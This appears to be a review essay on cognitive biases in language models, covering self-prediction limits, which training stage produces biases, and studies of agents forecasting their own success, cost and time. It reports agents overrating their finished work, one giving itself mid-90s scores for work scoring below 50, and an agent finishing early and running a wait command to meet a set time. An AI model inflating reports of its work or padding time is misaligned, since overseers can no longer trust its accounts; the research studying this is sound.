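Resource rationality implies that errors should shrink as more computation becomes available. Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, propose a cause that extra computation alone wouldn't remove. The cause is metacognitive myopia, an idea from the psychologist Klaus Fiedler, who used it to describe how people use the information in front of them accurately but rarely question its history or validity.

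Scholten and colleagues argue that LLMs lack both *monitoring*, which means checking the quality of information and reasoning, and *control*, which means correcting the problems that monitoring finds. They attribute five kinds of error to this:

- relying on invalid sources;
- giving repeated information too much weight;
- ignoring how the available examples came to be selected;
- preferring options that the text mentions more often;
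- confusing patterns in a whole group with patterns in its parts.

One example of the effect of repetition uses three collections of text about military spending. All three contain the same four arguments for an increase and the same two against. Four more arguments against it each appear in only one collection. Someone who counted each argument once would find four for and six against. Counting every copy gives 12 for and 10 against, so a model that learns from the copies may favour the increase.

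How examples are selected matters more for self-prediction. On programming forums, people who know an answer tend to post it, while those who don't usually post nothing. Suppose 1,000 people read a hard question, 50 reply and 40 of those are right. Then 4 per cent of the readers gave a correct answer, but 80 per cent of the replies are correct and none is "I don't know". A model trained on the replies would learn that people generally answer such questions and usually get them right. Scholten and colleagues think this is why LLMs so rarely admit their limitations on complex or unfamiliar programming tasks.

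The explanation is plausible, but it is a theory presented without an experiment that tests it. The claim that LLMs lack monitoring also looks too strong, because the models that Barkan and colleagues tested could predict, better than chance, which tasks they would succeed at. The account requires both flawed or selective text and a failure to check it, so it complements inheritance more than it replaces it. Missing checks also differ from a limit on computation because developers might be able to add them.

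### Limits on predicting oneself

Some limits apply to self-prediction in particular, and no amount of data or computing power removes them. The simplest comes from a *diagonal argument*, a type of proof that Alan Turing used to show that some questions have no general method of solution. Imagine an agent that has to choose between A and B, and hears a prediction of its choice beforehand:

1. The agent follows the rule "do whatever the prediction says I won't do".
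2. If the prediction is A, the agent chooses B.
3. If the prediction is B, the agent chooses A.
4. Both possible predictions are wrong, so no announced prediction can be right.

It makes no difference whether the prediction comes from someone else or from the agent itself. The agent needn't be intelligent either, since a few lines of code can follow the rule.

Announcing a probability doesn't help much. Suppose the agent chooses B whenever the announced probability of A is above 50 per cent, and A otherwise. The best forecast is then 50 per cent, with a squared error of 0.25, the same as a forecaster would get by always saying 50 per cent.

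The argument depends on the agent both hearing the prediction and acting against it. A prediction the agent never hears can be right every time. An announced prediction can also be right if the agent's response changes gradually with the prediction. Suppose a student relaxes after hearing a long forecast for a thesis and hurries after a short one, so that a forecast of *t* days leads the student to finish in 20 + *t*/2 days. A forecast of 30 days leads to 35, and a forecast of 60 leads to 50, but a forecast of 40 is correct.

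The physicist Seth Lloyd made a related argument about time in *A Turing test for free will* (2012). He concluded that a decider can't, in general, foresee its own decision any faster than by going through the process of deciding. A simplified version of the proof runs like this:

1. Suppose some method could foresee the decision of any program, always in fewer steps than the program itself needs.
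2. Write a program that applies the method to itself, waits for the answer and then chooses the opposite.
3. The method has to answer before the program decides, so the program has time to make the answer wrong.
4. The method therefore fails for this program, which contradicts the supposition.

The proof rules out a shortcut that works for every decider, but particular deciders can be easy to predict. A model that has refused every request of a certain kind for a year can forecast another refusal without working through the next request. An outside observer with a faster computer can also run a copy of the program and see the result first, provided the original can't do the same to the observer.

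Both arguments rule out perfect self-prediction, but neither implies that the errors will go in one direction. If the contrary agent hears "A" fifty times and "B" fifty times, all 100 predictions are wrong, but the predicted number of A's is exactly right. The Cornell students, by contrast, overestimated how many of them would buy a daffodil, and the logic of self-reference doesn't make overestimates more likely than underestimates.

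Lloyd's limit could lead to a bias when combined with early stopping. A decider that can't work through the whole decision in advance has to start its forecast from something that takes less work, then adjust it. The students probably started from their good intentions. A language model might start from what people write about themselves, or from what its training rewarded it for saying, and its errors would then tend in the same direction as any bias in that starting point.

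## Which stage of training produces the biases

The possible causes of a model's biases act at different times. A model that copies errors from text should make them as soon as pretraining ends, whereas errors that come from human ratings should appear only in post-training. Some measured biases might also be accidents of one training run, and would change if the developer repeated it. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by comparing models at different stages, but their results seem to conflict.

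### Before and after instruction tuning

In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) compared base models with versions that had been instruction-tuned, a form of supervised fine-tuning on instructions and good answers. They tested three biases, including the certainty effect. People tend to prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000, but they also tend to prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. The second choice is the first with both probabilities multiplied by four, so someone who maximises expected utility would choose the same prize both times.

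Another of the three biases was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's validity by how believable its conclusion is. The scores below show how much the biasing feature changed the share of answers that picked a target option. Positive scores again match the human error. The belief bias scores are for invalid arguments. The tuned GPT-3 model had also gone through RLHF.

| Model family | Certainty effect, base | Certainty effect, tuned | Belief bias, base | Belief bias, tuned |
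|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| T5 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

The researchers concluded that tuning introduces biases or amplifies existing ones. But a base model can score zero for bias either because it is unbiased or because it isn't answering the question. In tests of the third bias, the decoy effect, base GPT-3 almost always picked the last option, whatever the options were. Among the GPT-3 models, the ones that judged arguments more accurately also showed more belief bias, as we would expect if a model has to understand an argument before its conclusion can mislead it.

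One result suggests that tuning can reveal a bias that was already in the base model. Itzhak and colleagues showed base Mistral a few unrelated choices, such as one between a white shirt and a black one, so that it could learn the format. Its certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's. The other base models' scores stayed low after similar examples, and the researchers left the origin of the biases open.

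Instruction tuning can also reduce a bias. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models that the Barcelona Supercomputing Center built for European languages. On multiple-choice science questions, the smallest base model strongly favoured the first answer, with an effect size of 0.79. After instruction tuning, the effect size fell to 0.05. In a larger model, it fell from 0.23 to 0.01.

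### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak and colleagues returned to the question in 2025, with the experiment that led them to name pretraining as the main source. They used two older models with public training data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo's developers had tuned it on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and assistants. T5's had tuned it on Flan, which combines more than 1,000 language tasks. On some tests the tuned models erred in opposite directions, so swapping the datasets could show whether the errors followed the data or the base model. The experiment had four steps:

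1. Finetune each base model on its own dataset three times, changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the examples and some starting values.
2. Finetune each base model on the other's dataset, again with three seeds, which makes 12 models in all.
3. Test every model for 32 biases, 30 of them from Malberg and colleagues' test set, and treat the scores as a vector, so that each model is a point in a 32-dimensional space.
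4. Group the points by base model and then by dataset, and see which grouping puts similar models together.

Belief bias on valid arguments gave the result one would hope for if pretraining were the source. These are averages over three seeds:

| Base model | Tuned on Tulu-2 | Tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The choice of dataset made almost no difference, while the two base models kept their opposite signs.

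Scores for many other biases depended heavily on the random seed. OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias with the three seeds. The third run alone would have suggested a human-like bias, and either of the other two would have suggested its reverse. Averaging over seeds helped, but the averages still correlated only moderately with the scores of the developers' own tuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5). A single training run is therefore weak evidence about where a bias comes from.

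To compare whole patterns of bias, the researchers used several measures, including the silhouette score, which compares each model's distance from others in its group with its distance from the other group. A score of 1 means the groups are tight and well separated, and 0 means they overlap. The researchers calculated it twice, first describing each model by one score per bias, then using a separate score for each management scenario. They also ran K-means, an algorithm that sorts the models into groups without using information about how they were trained.

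| Grouping | OLMo and T5, by bias | OLMo and T5, by scenario | Llama 2 and Mistral, by scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| K-means | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.089 |
| Random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

Grouping by base model clearly did better than grouping by instruction data, and it matched or beat the algorithm, but all the scores were close to zero. In the 32-dimensional space, models with different base models were about 12 per cent further apart than models with the same one (1.327 against 1.183). Models with different instruction data were about 4 per cent further apart than models with the same data. Pretraining mattered more than the choice of instruction dataset, but neither accounted for most of the variation between models.

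The last column shows a check on six models that other groups had built from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. It supports the same conclusion, but there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three. Even a perfect result would therefore occur by chance one time in ten, which is too often to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

To save computing power in the main experiment, Itzhak and colleagues also used a light form of finetuning called LoRA, which trains a relatively small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their models kept at least 85 per cent of the usual improvement on a general knowledge test, but much less of the bias. The developers' own version of T5 scored 0.90 for in-group bias, 0.86 for status quo bias and 0.50 for belief bias on valid arguments, while the LoRA versions averaged 0.19, 0.19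 and 0.10. Full finetuning probably affects bias more than this experiment shows, although the fully finetuned Llama and Mistral models still grouped by base model.

The experiment provides very little evidence about which stage of training produces errors of self-prediction, because the models showed hardly any optimism bias or planning fallacy. Average scores for both were between 0.00 and 0.04 in all four combinations of base model and dataset.

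### Optimism or incoherence?

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict this one, that post-training determines whether a model is optimistic or pessimistic. They wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam, and asked models for the probability of success and, separately, the probability of failure. Their measure, in percentage points, is

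Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)).

They call a positive Skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. Of the 16 models in their main test, 14 had a positive Skew. They then compared 11 base models with the chat versions that developers made from them. The chat model's Skew was 5.6 to 16.2 points lower than the base model's in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family, and 15.2 to 40.9 points higher in all four pairs from Meta's Llama family. It was 53.5 points higher in the one pair from Google's Gemma family and 2.8 points lower in the one from Mistral.

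The models in each pair share the same architecture and pretraining, so this is good evidence that post-training changed their answers. Some of the base scores are unreliable, because two of the Llama base models gave a readable answer only about 60 per cent of the time, and the Mistral base model only 11 per cent.

The bigger problem is the measure. Removing the brackets gives

Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100.

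Swapping the probabilities of success and failure doesn't change the Skew. It is +20 whether a model gives success 80 per cent and failure 40 per cent or the reverse. If a venture nearly always fails, a model that gives it a 90 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of failure is wildly optimistic, but its Skew is zero. Cho and Koshiyama introduce their method with a model that gives a start-up a 70 per cent chance of success and a 15 per cent chance of failure. Their formula scores this as −15, which they would call pessimistic, although the model rates success as more than four times as likely as failure.

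Skew measures incoherence, or how far the probabilities of an event and its opposite are from adding up to 100. A model that adds 5 points to the probability of whichever event a question names will have a Skew of +10, even if it has no preference for good outcomes. We need the separate probabilities of success and failure to tell whether a model favours success. Cho and Koshiyama report these for six models, from a smaller pilot run. The last column below shows the average probability of success minus the average probability of failure.

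| Model | P(success) | P(failure) | Skew | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | −6.6 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | −5.5 |

Haiku and Gemini Pro count as optimistic on Skew, but they leaned further towards failure than Sonnet, the only one of the six labelled pessimistic. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge that GPT-5.4-mini overrates both success and failure, yet they call Haiku and Gemini Pro moderately optimistic because they overrate failure, when overrating failure is a sign of pessimism. Even the last column can only rank the models against one another. It can't show which are biased, since nobody knows how often these imaginary students and start-ups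 would succeed.

We don't have separate probabilities for the base and chat pairs, so we don't know whether post-training made any of the models more optimistic. It did change their coherence, improving it in some models and worsening it in others. Qwen3-14B's two probabilities added up to 116 on average before post-training and 100 after it, while Llama-3.1-8B's total went from 102 to 122. The smallest Llama model's total rose the most in its family, from 66 to 107. If that rise were counted as optimism, it would be a large gain, but it brought the total closer to 100 and so made the model much more coherent.

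### How both findings can be true

*OptimismBench* shows that post-training can change one measure a lot, and the 2025 experiment shows that models with the same pretraining tend to keep similar patterns across many measures. Both can be true. Suppose base model A scores 0.1 for some bias and base model B scores 0.4, and that one instruction dataset adds nothing to the score while another adds 0.2. The finetuned versions of A then score 0.1 and 0.3, and those of B score 0.4 and 0.6. The second dataset triples A's bias, but the models still group by base model, because those with the same base are 0.2 apart and those with the same dataset are 0.3 apart.

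Swapping datasets also can't reveal an effect that both datasets produce. If all instruction tuning raised the certainty effect by 0.2, every model in the experiment would score 0.2 higher and the distances between them would stay the same. Only a comparison with the base models would show the increase, and *Instructed to Bias* found large increases in that comparison.

In a newer study, *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) followed Olmo-3-7B through its whole training. They tested its four released stages on 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice, such as naming a random popular butterfly. They counted the model as biased on a request if it gave the same answer in at least 20 of 30 attempts. They also put each request into 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. If the model mostly kept giving the same answer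 across these situations, they called the bias deep, and otherwise shallow.

The base model was biased on 17.8 per cent of requests. This rose to 35.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, 46.2 per cent after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and 51.5 per cent after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Shallow biases accounted for nearly all of the increase, rising from 8.0 to 38.9 per cent, while deep biases rose only from 9.8 to 12.6 per cent. After supervised fine-tuning, the deepest biases matched the base model's top answer 62.3 per cent of the time, and the shallowest 20.7 per cent.

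This suggests that pretraining produces most of the lasting preferences, and later training adds many that depend on how the prompt is worded. The evidence is indirect, though, because repeating an answer isn't always a cognitive bias. Always answering "monarch" is a mistake when the task is to pick a butterfly at random, but a monarch is a reasonable choice for an invitation.

### Pretraining is not the same as human text

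Even if all the biases came from pretraining, models might not have copied them from people. OLMo and T5 differ in size, architecture and training data, and any of these differences could explain why their biases differ. A limit that all reasoners share might also produce errors during pretraining, and those errors might vary with the network's architecture.

Even if later training affects a model's biases, the model could still be copying human errors, because instruction datasets often contain answers that people wrote. Vo and colleagues searched Olmo's instruction data for examples that might explain 1,590 of the model's biased answers, but could trace only a small fraction to a particular example.

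Differences between base models are another difficulty for the inheritance view. Most base models learn from similar collections of human writing, so copying should give them similar biases. The 2025 experiment found lasting differences between them, and some of these ran against the human pattern. OLMo scored about −0.2 for belief bias on valid arguments, which means that it accepted valid arguments less often when their conclusions were believable. Pretraining may well have caused this error, but OLMo couldn't have learned it by imitating how people usually reason.

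According to premise 3 of the inheritance argument, text, ratings and design pass on human errors. The stage experiments support this premise less strongly than the phrase "planted in pretraining" suggests, because they show that pretraining has a lasting influence on a model's biases but not how much of that influence comes from the errors in the text.

### A decisive test

To test for copying directly, researchers would have to change the bias in the text and keep everything else the same. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining the same model on different collections of text, but called it costly and unrealistic. Such an experiment on anchoring could work like this:

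1. Write thousands of documents in which people estimate the value of unfamiliar goods just after seeing an unrelated number.
2. Make three versions with the same topics, length and style. In one the estimates move towards the number, as people's do. In another they ignore it, and in the last they move away from it.
3. Pretrain identical models from scratch on each version, with several random seeds.
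4. Test the base models on new subjects and in new formats, after a few neutral examples to show them how to answer.
5. Give all the models the same post-training and test them again.

Writing new documents would be safer than deleting biased ones, given Resnik's argument that models can learn a bias from indirect traces. Testing on new subjects matters because a model that has merely memorised the documents would show anchoring only when asked about those goods. The possible causes predict different results:

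| Cause of anchoring | Text with human-like anchoring | Text without anchoring | Text with reversed anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying from text | Human-like bias | Little or no bias | Reversed bias |
| A limit shared with people | Human-like bias | Human-like bias | Human-like bias |
| Post-training | No bias until step 5 | No bias until step 5 | No bias until step 5 |

Real results would probably be a mixture. If the researchers mixed their documents with ordinary web text, every model would also be trained on many real examples of human anchoring. Differences between the three groups would still show that copying happens, but the researchers would have to control all of the training text to learn what a model would do without human anchoring.

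The same design would work for self-prediction. The documents could be work diaries in which people's time estimates are too short, accurate or too long. If only the models trained on the too-short estimates underestimated their own working time, they would have inherited the planning fallacy from those estimates.

Three seeds would not be enough. In the 2025 experiment, anchoring scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of roughly 0.1. If pretraining runs vary by a similar amount, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 between two versions of the training text would require about 16 runs on each version. That many runs would be infeasible for a leading model but feasible for a very small one.

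*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) comes closest to this approach. It proposes using BabyLMs, small models trained on much less text than usual, as a cheap way to study how to remove bias during pretraining. It compared the BabyLM text with a reconstruction of the roughly 3 billion tokens used to train BERT, an early language model. Men appeared more often than women in both collections, and the resulting models were biased towards men. This is consistent with models copying bias from their training text, but the study is about social prejudice, and without a balanced collection it can't show what a model would learn from balanced text. Very small models may also be unsuitable for testing errors of reasoning, because a model that can't follow a question about an estimate will show no anchoring, whatever its training text contained.

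## How well AI agents predict their success, cost and time

The last section's tests of optimism and the planning fallacy used invented stories about managers. In other experiments, a model forecasts its own work and researchers check the forecast against the result. Most of these experiments test agents, which are models that use tools, such as a command line or a search engine, to carry out tasks in many steps. Agents tend to overestimate their chance of success, as people do, and to underestimate how many tokens a task will take. But the leading models usually overestimate how much time they need, the reverse of the planning fallacy.

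### Success before the attempt

Barkan and colleagues took their 1,140 programming tasks from BigCodeBench, a public test set of short Python problems. They showed each model a task, told it not to solve it yet, and asked for the probability that it could solve it in one attempt. The prompt warned that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". In a separate session, the model wrote the program, and automatic tests checked whether it worked. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning in the models that have it, because a model could otherwise solve the problem before making its prediction.

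Every model was overconfident despite the warning. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as capability rose, but most Claude models were worse than several GPT and Llama models at distinguishing tasks they could do from tasks they couldn't.

The models overestimated themselves, as did the students who expected better exam grades than they got. We can't compare the sizes of these errors because nobody gave the programming tasks to people. The closest evidence that Barkan and colleagues cite is a study by Cash and colleagues that used trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures. In that study, LLMs were about as good as people, or better, at telling apart the questions they would get right and wrong.

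### Contracts with a penalty

In the second experiment, each model played a software contractor and received nine contract offers in a row. Each contract paid $1 for a working program and charged $1 for a faulty one. The researchers used all 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks, drawing equally from 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that none had. Excluding tasks that only some of the models had solved probably made the decisions easier than in ordinary work, where many tasks are near the limit of a model's ability.

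An agent that expects to succeed 80 per cent of the time expects to earn

0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $1 = $0.60

per contract, so it should accept all nine. Since it can do only half of the tasks, it will earn nothing on average. An agent with perfect foresight would accept half the contracts and earn an average of $0.50 per offer. Before each decision, the models could see their earlier programs, the results and their total profit, so they had the kind of record that Buehler's thesis students neglected.

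Some models learned from this record. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first. GPT-4.1 kept predicting success at almost the same rate and earned roughly nothing throughout, and Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. No model's average forecast fell as low as the true rate of 50 per cent.

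That last result is less damning than it sounds, because eight contracts provide little evidence. Suppose a forecaster starts by predicting a 90 per cent chance of success, as confidently as if it had seen nine successes in ten attempts, and then succeeds at four of eight contracts. By Bayes' rule, it should now predict (9 + 4)/(10 + 8), or 72 per cent. A forecast above 50 per cent can therefore still be reasonable, but GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecast, which is much harder to defend.

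The models that earned more did so mostly by accepting fewer contracts. They had hardly improved at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. Suppose a model accepts only the half of the contracts with its highest forecasts and succeeds at 65 per cent of them. Its average profit per offer is 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.35), or $0.15. If its forecasts ranked the contracts in the same order but were all high enough for it to accept every one, it would earn nothing.

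### Were the choices rational?

Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' decisions made sense given their forecasts. For each level of profit so far, they found the forecast that best separated the contracts a model accepted from those it declined. These cut-offs correctly predicted most of the decisions. An agent with profit *w* should be indifferent to a contract whose chance of success is exactly at its cut-off *p*, so

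*p* · *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*),

where *u*(*w*) is the utility of having profit *w*. The researchers used this equation to work out each model's utility function. All the functions rose with profit, as they should for an agent that is trying to make money, and all showed risk aversion. They concluded that the models chose approximately rationally given their stated probabilities, but that the probabilities were too high.

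The experiment shows that the stated probabilities are closely related to what the models do, which is a good reason to take them seriously. The apparent risk aversion, however, could come from models discounting their own inflated forecasts. If we set *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1, a cut-off of 80 per cent gives *u*(−1) = −0.8/0.2 = −4, so a lost dollar counts four times as much as a gained one. But if only half of the tasks rated at 80 per cent succeed, a model that corrects for this should use the same cut-off even if it has no aversion to risk.

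These explanations are hard to separate because the prompt told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. Some of the apparent learning may therefore have been the models following instructions, although they all had the same prompt and only some improved.

### Confidence during the work

The third experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs from real software projects. The researchers could run 499 of them. Ten models could each make up to 70 tool calls per bug, such as running a command or editing a file. After each call, they estimated their chance of eventually fixing the bug. The researchers emphasised in the instructions that accurate estimates mattered more than success.

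All ten models that Barkan and colleagues tested were overconfident. Most didn't make better forecasts as they became familiar with each task, though the researchers had expected them to. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. Models that used hidden reasoning were no better at forecasting than the others, and some were worse.

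The Sonnet models got better at telling successes from failures early in the work, but ended up worse at it than when they started. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on tasks they went on to fail, but by the end, confidence on the failed tasks had largely caught up. We would expect this pattern if a model judges its progress by how much work it has done, because a wrong fix can take as many steps as a right one. Several Sonnet models told successes from failures much better when the researchers asked them to reflect on their submitted answers, so they could apparently detect some failures they had missed while working.

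Four OpenAI models were significantly better at telling successes from failures after finishing than after their first tool call, so not all LLMs show the Sonnet pattern. The measured overconfidence depends on the hidden tests being right, since a test that rejects a working fix makes an accurate forecast look overconfident.

The newest models in these experiments date from late 2025, but *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports some results for later ones. In its preliminary studies, agents received a compiled program and its documentation, and had to write a replacement from scratch. Each agent then estimated its score out of 100, which the researchers compared with its score on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overrated itself, sometimes giving itself a mid-90s score for work that scored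 below 50.

Claude Opus 5, however, usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points. These were judgments of finished work, not quite forecasts, but they suggest that even the direction of the error can differ between models with broadly similar training.

### Cost

Developers usually charge for LLMs by the token, so a forecast of token use is a forecast of cost. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested such forecasts as follows:

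1. An agent attempts a task with no spending limit, and the researchers record every step.
2. They show the same model the record up to a certain step, and how much it has used so far.
3. The model gives a range for what it still needs, or declares that it can't finish within a stated budget.
4. The researchers compare the range with what the agent actually used from that step onwards.

Replaying the record keeps the tokens used for forecasting separate from those used for the task. The researchers tested five models on box-pushing puzzles, questions that required searching, software faults, and a simulated business with budgets for money, time and storage space.

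A range scores zero if it misses the true figure. Otherwise, it scores 1 minus the ratio of its width to the true figure. If the agent needs another 1,000 tokens, a range of 900 to 1,200 scores 1 − 300/1,000 = 0.7, while a range of 500 to 900 scores zero because it doesn't include 1,000. Without the penalty for width, a model could score well by always giving a very wide range.

The ranges usually missed the true figure. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranges in the business simulation were the most accurate, and only half of them contained it. In all 20 combinations of model and task type, the ranges were too low more often than too high at every stage of the work. In a pilot study on the puzzles and search questions, models gave a single figure at the start, and these figures were also too low more often than too high. The models that did worse on a task tended to be more optimistic.

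The models were also slow to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget, and they mostly changed their forecasts only in the last fifth of the run. Even so, stopping a run as soon as the model predicted that it could not succeed would have saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

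A second study of programming tasks, *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), also found that every model it tested underestimated how many tokens it would need. The forecasts were only modestly related to actual use. Some models explored a task at length before giving a number. Most forecasts used less than half as many tokens as doing the task, but that is still a lot for a rough estimate.

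This looks like the planning fallacy, applied to tokens instead of days, but optimism may not fully explain it. According to figures cited in *TokenCast* (2026), the same task can use up to 30 times as many tokens in one run as in another. Suppose a task uses 10,000 tokens in 40 per cent of runs, 20,000 in another 30 per cent and 50,000 in the rest. A model that correctly predicts the most likely figure, 10,000, will be too low 60 per cent of the time. To rule out this explanation, we would need to compare the average forecast with the average number of tokens used, which is 25,000 here, rather than just count how often the forecasts were too low.

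### Time

Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models how many seconds they would take on each of 68 tasks, such as writing a haiku or a small program, and then timed them. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran a similar test on 222 longer tasks from 18 existing benchmarks. They tested three recent agents: GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's programming tool Codex, and Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code. The agents predicted their time in one session and did the work in another, with no time limit.

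The table compares these forecasts with those of the thesis students. A figure below 1 means the forecast was too short, and a figure above 1 means it was too long.

| Forecaster | Work | Forecast divided by actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology students | Theses | 0.61 |
| GPT-5 | 68 short tasks | 6.11 |
| GPT-4o | 68 short tasks | 3.60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68 short tasks | 0.78 |
| OLMo3-7B | 68 short tasks | 0.55 |
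| GPT-5.6 Sol | 222 agent tasks | about 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 222 agent tasks | 1.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 222 agent tasks | 1.3 |

The averages are of different kinds (medians for the short tasks and geometric means for the agent tasks), so only large differences between them matter. The overestimates of four to seven times in Garikaparthi's summary apply only to the two OpenAI models, which often predicted tens of seconds or minutes for work that took a few seconds. The two small open models typically guessed too low, and their forecasts had no significant relation to the actual times, so the similarity between OLMo's 0.55 and the students' 0.61 is probably a coincidence.

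The newer agents came closer. All three had a median forecast of 15 minutes, while their median working times were 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Most forecasts were too long: 63 per cent of Fable's, 66 per cent of Astra's and 83 per cent of Sol's. Individual forecasts were still poor, and even Fable's were typically too long or too short by a factor of 2.6.

An agent's time forecasts can be roughly right on average even if it can't predict its own speed. In one of the preliminary studies, Opus 4.8 forecast an average of 99 minutes for rebuilding a program and took 85, while GPT-5.5 forecast 72 minutes for the same kind of work and took 17.5. Both models guessed about an hour and a half for most jobs, and Opus happened to work at a speed that made this roughly right. When one job took ten times as long as another, its forecast was typically only about 1.5 to 1.7 times as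 long. In the later study of 222 tasks, Fable's and Sol's forecasts rose nearly eightfold for the same difference.

Agents can also be better at working for a set time than at predicting how long they will take. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents how long to work, Astra finished within 5 per cent of the requested time in 63 per cent of runs. Its forecasts of how long it would take on its own were typically off by a factor of 2.9. Meeting a set time is easier because the agent can check a clock as it works and use up any time left over. In 14 of the 158 runs that the researchers could classify, Astra appeared to finish early and then ran a command to wait.

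A few of Garikaparthi's results do resemble the planning fallacy. GPT-4o failed at four of six multi-step jobs, each after about ten minutes, and its forecasts were too short for three of them. Like the thesis students' plans, a forecast based on a successful attempt will be too short if the agent gets stuck. This could also be one reason token forecasts are too low.

### Human durations or a missing clock

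When a model predicts that a job of a few seconds will take a minute, it may be giving the time such a job would take a person, which it learned from human writing. Garikaparthi emphasises another explanation, that a language model observes tokens and not elapsed time. The same 200 tokens might take 4 seconds on one computer and 20 on another, and the prompt doesn't specify which computer the model is running on.

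If the first explanation is right, the models may have inherited the planning fallacy even though they overestimate their own time. A model that copies people's underestimates can still overestimate how long it will take itself, because it works much faster than people. Researchers could test this by asking models how long tasks take people and comparing the answers with measured human times, but these two studies didn't.

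Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested the human-text explanation more directly by asking Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in about 4,100 short sessions, how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Fable's estimates for the human were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long, so these models don't simply repeat human durations. For one very large programming project, Fable predicted 8 hours for itself and 4,000 for a person.

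The models may still start from human durations and adjust too little. Neither model predicted that it would be faster than a person on short tasks, but the predicted advantage grew to about tenfold on long ones. In an earlier comparison with actual times, the same two models' forecasts were least accurate on the short tasks. We would expect this if they started from human durations, since on those tasks they made no allowance for their own speed.

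Sol estimates that a person would take about three times as long as it would, and its forecasts for itself are about three times too long. If both figures held for the same tasks, Sol's true time would be a ninth of its estimate for a person. Sol would have divided that estimate by three instead of nine, which is half the necessary adjustment on a logarithmic scale. The two figures come from different tasks, so this is only a rough illustration.

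Good evidence also supports the missing-clock explanation. In another experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the three main agents how long a finished job had taken. The agents were nearly right when they could see their own logs, which contained timestamps. When the researchers removed the timestamps and other time cues, Sol's typical error grew from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38, and Fable's and Astra's grew to about 2.6. Most of the increase for Sol and Astra came from short science questions, but some remained when the researchers excluded those questions.

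Varying how much a model reasons gives further evidence for this. GPT-5's median forecast was 7.8 times too long at its lowest reasoning setting and 3.8 times too long at its highest. Garikaparthi attributes the smaller error to GPT-5 working more slowly, and so closer to human speed, not to better self-knowledge. Qwen3-8B produces three to five times as many tokens when its optional thinking mode is on. Its forecasts didn't rise to match the extra work, so they went from slightly too short to much too short.

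His remaining evidence is weaker. He selected 11 pairs of tasks in which the one that looked harder took less time, and GPT-5 correctly identified the slower task in only two. This suggests that it estimates time from how hard a task looks. But he tested four models, and if all of them had guessed at random, at least one would have done this badly about 12 per cent of the time.

Lacking a clock doesn't by itself explain the direction of the error, because a model that doesn't know its own speed could guess too low as easily as too high. The small open models did guess too low, which is also evidence against the idea that training on human text always makes models estimate how long a human would take. The larger models probably start from the durations in human writing and lack the information to adjust them properly.

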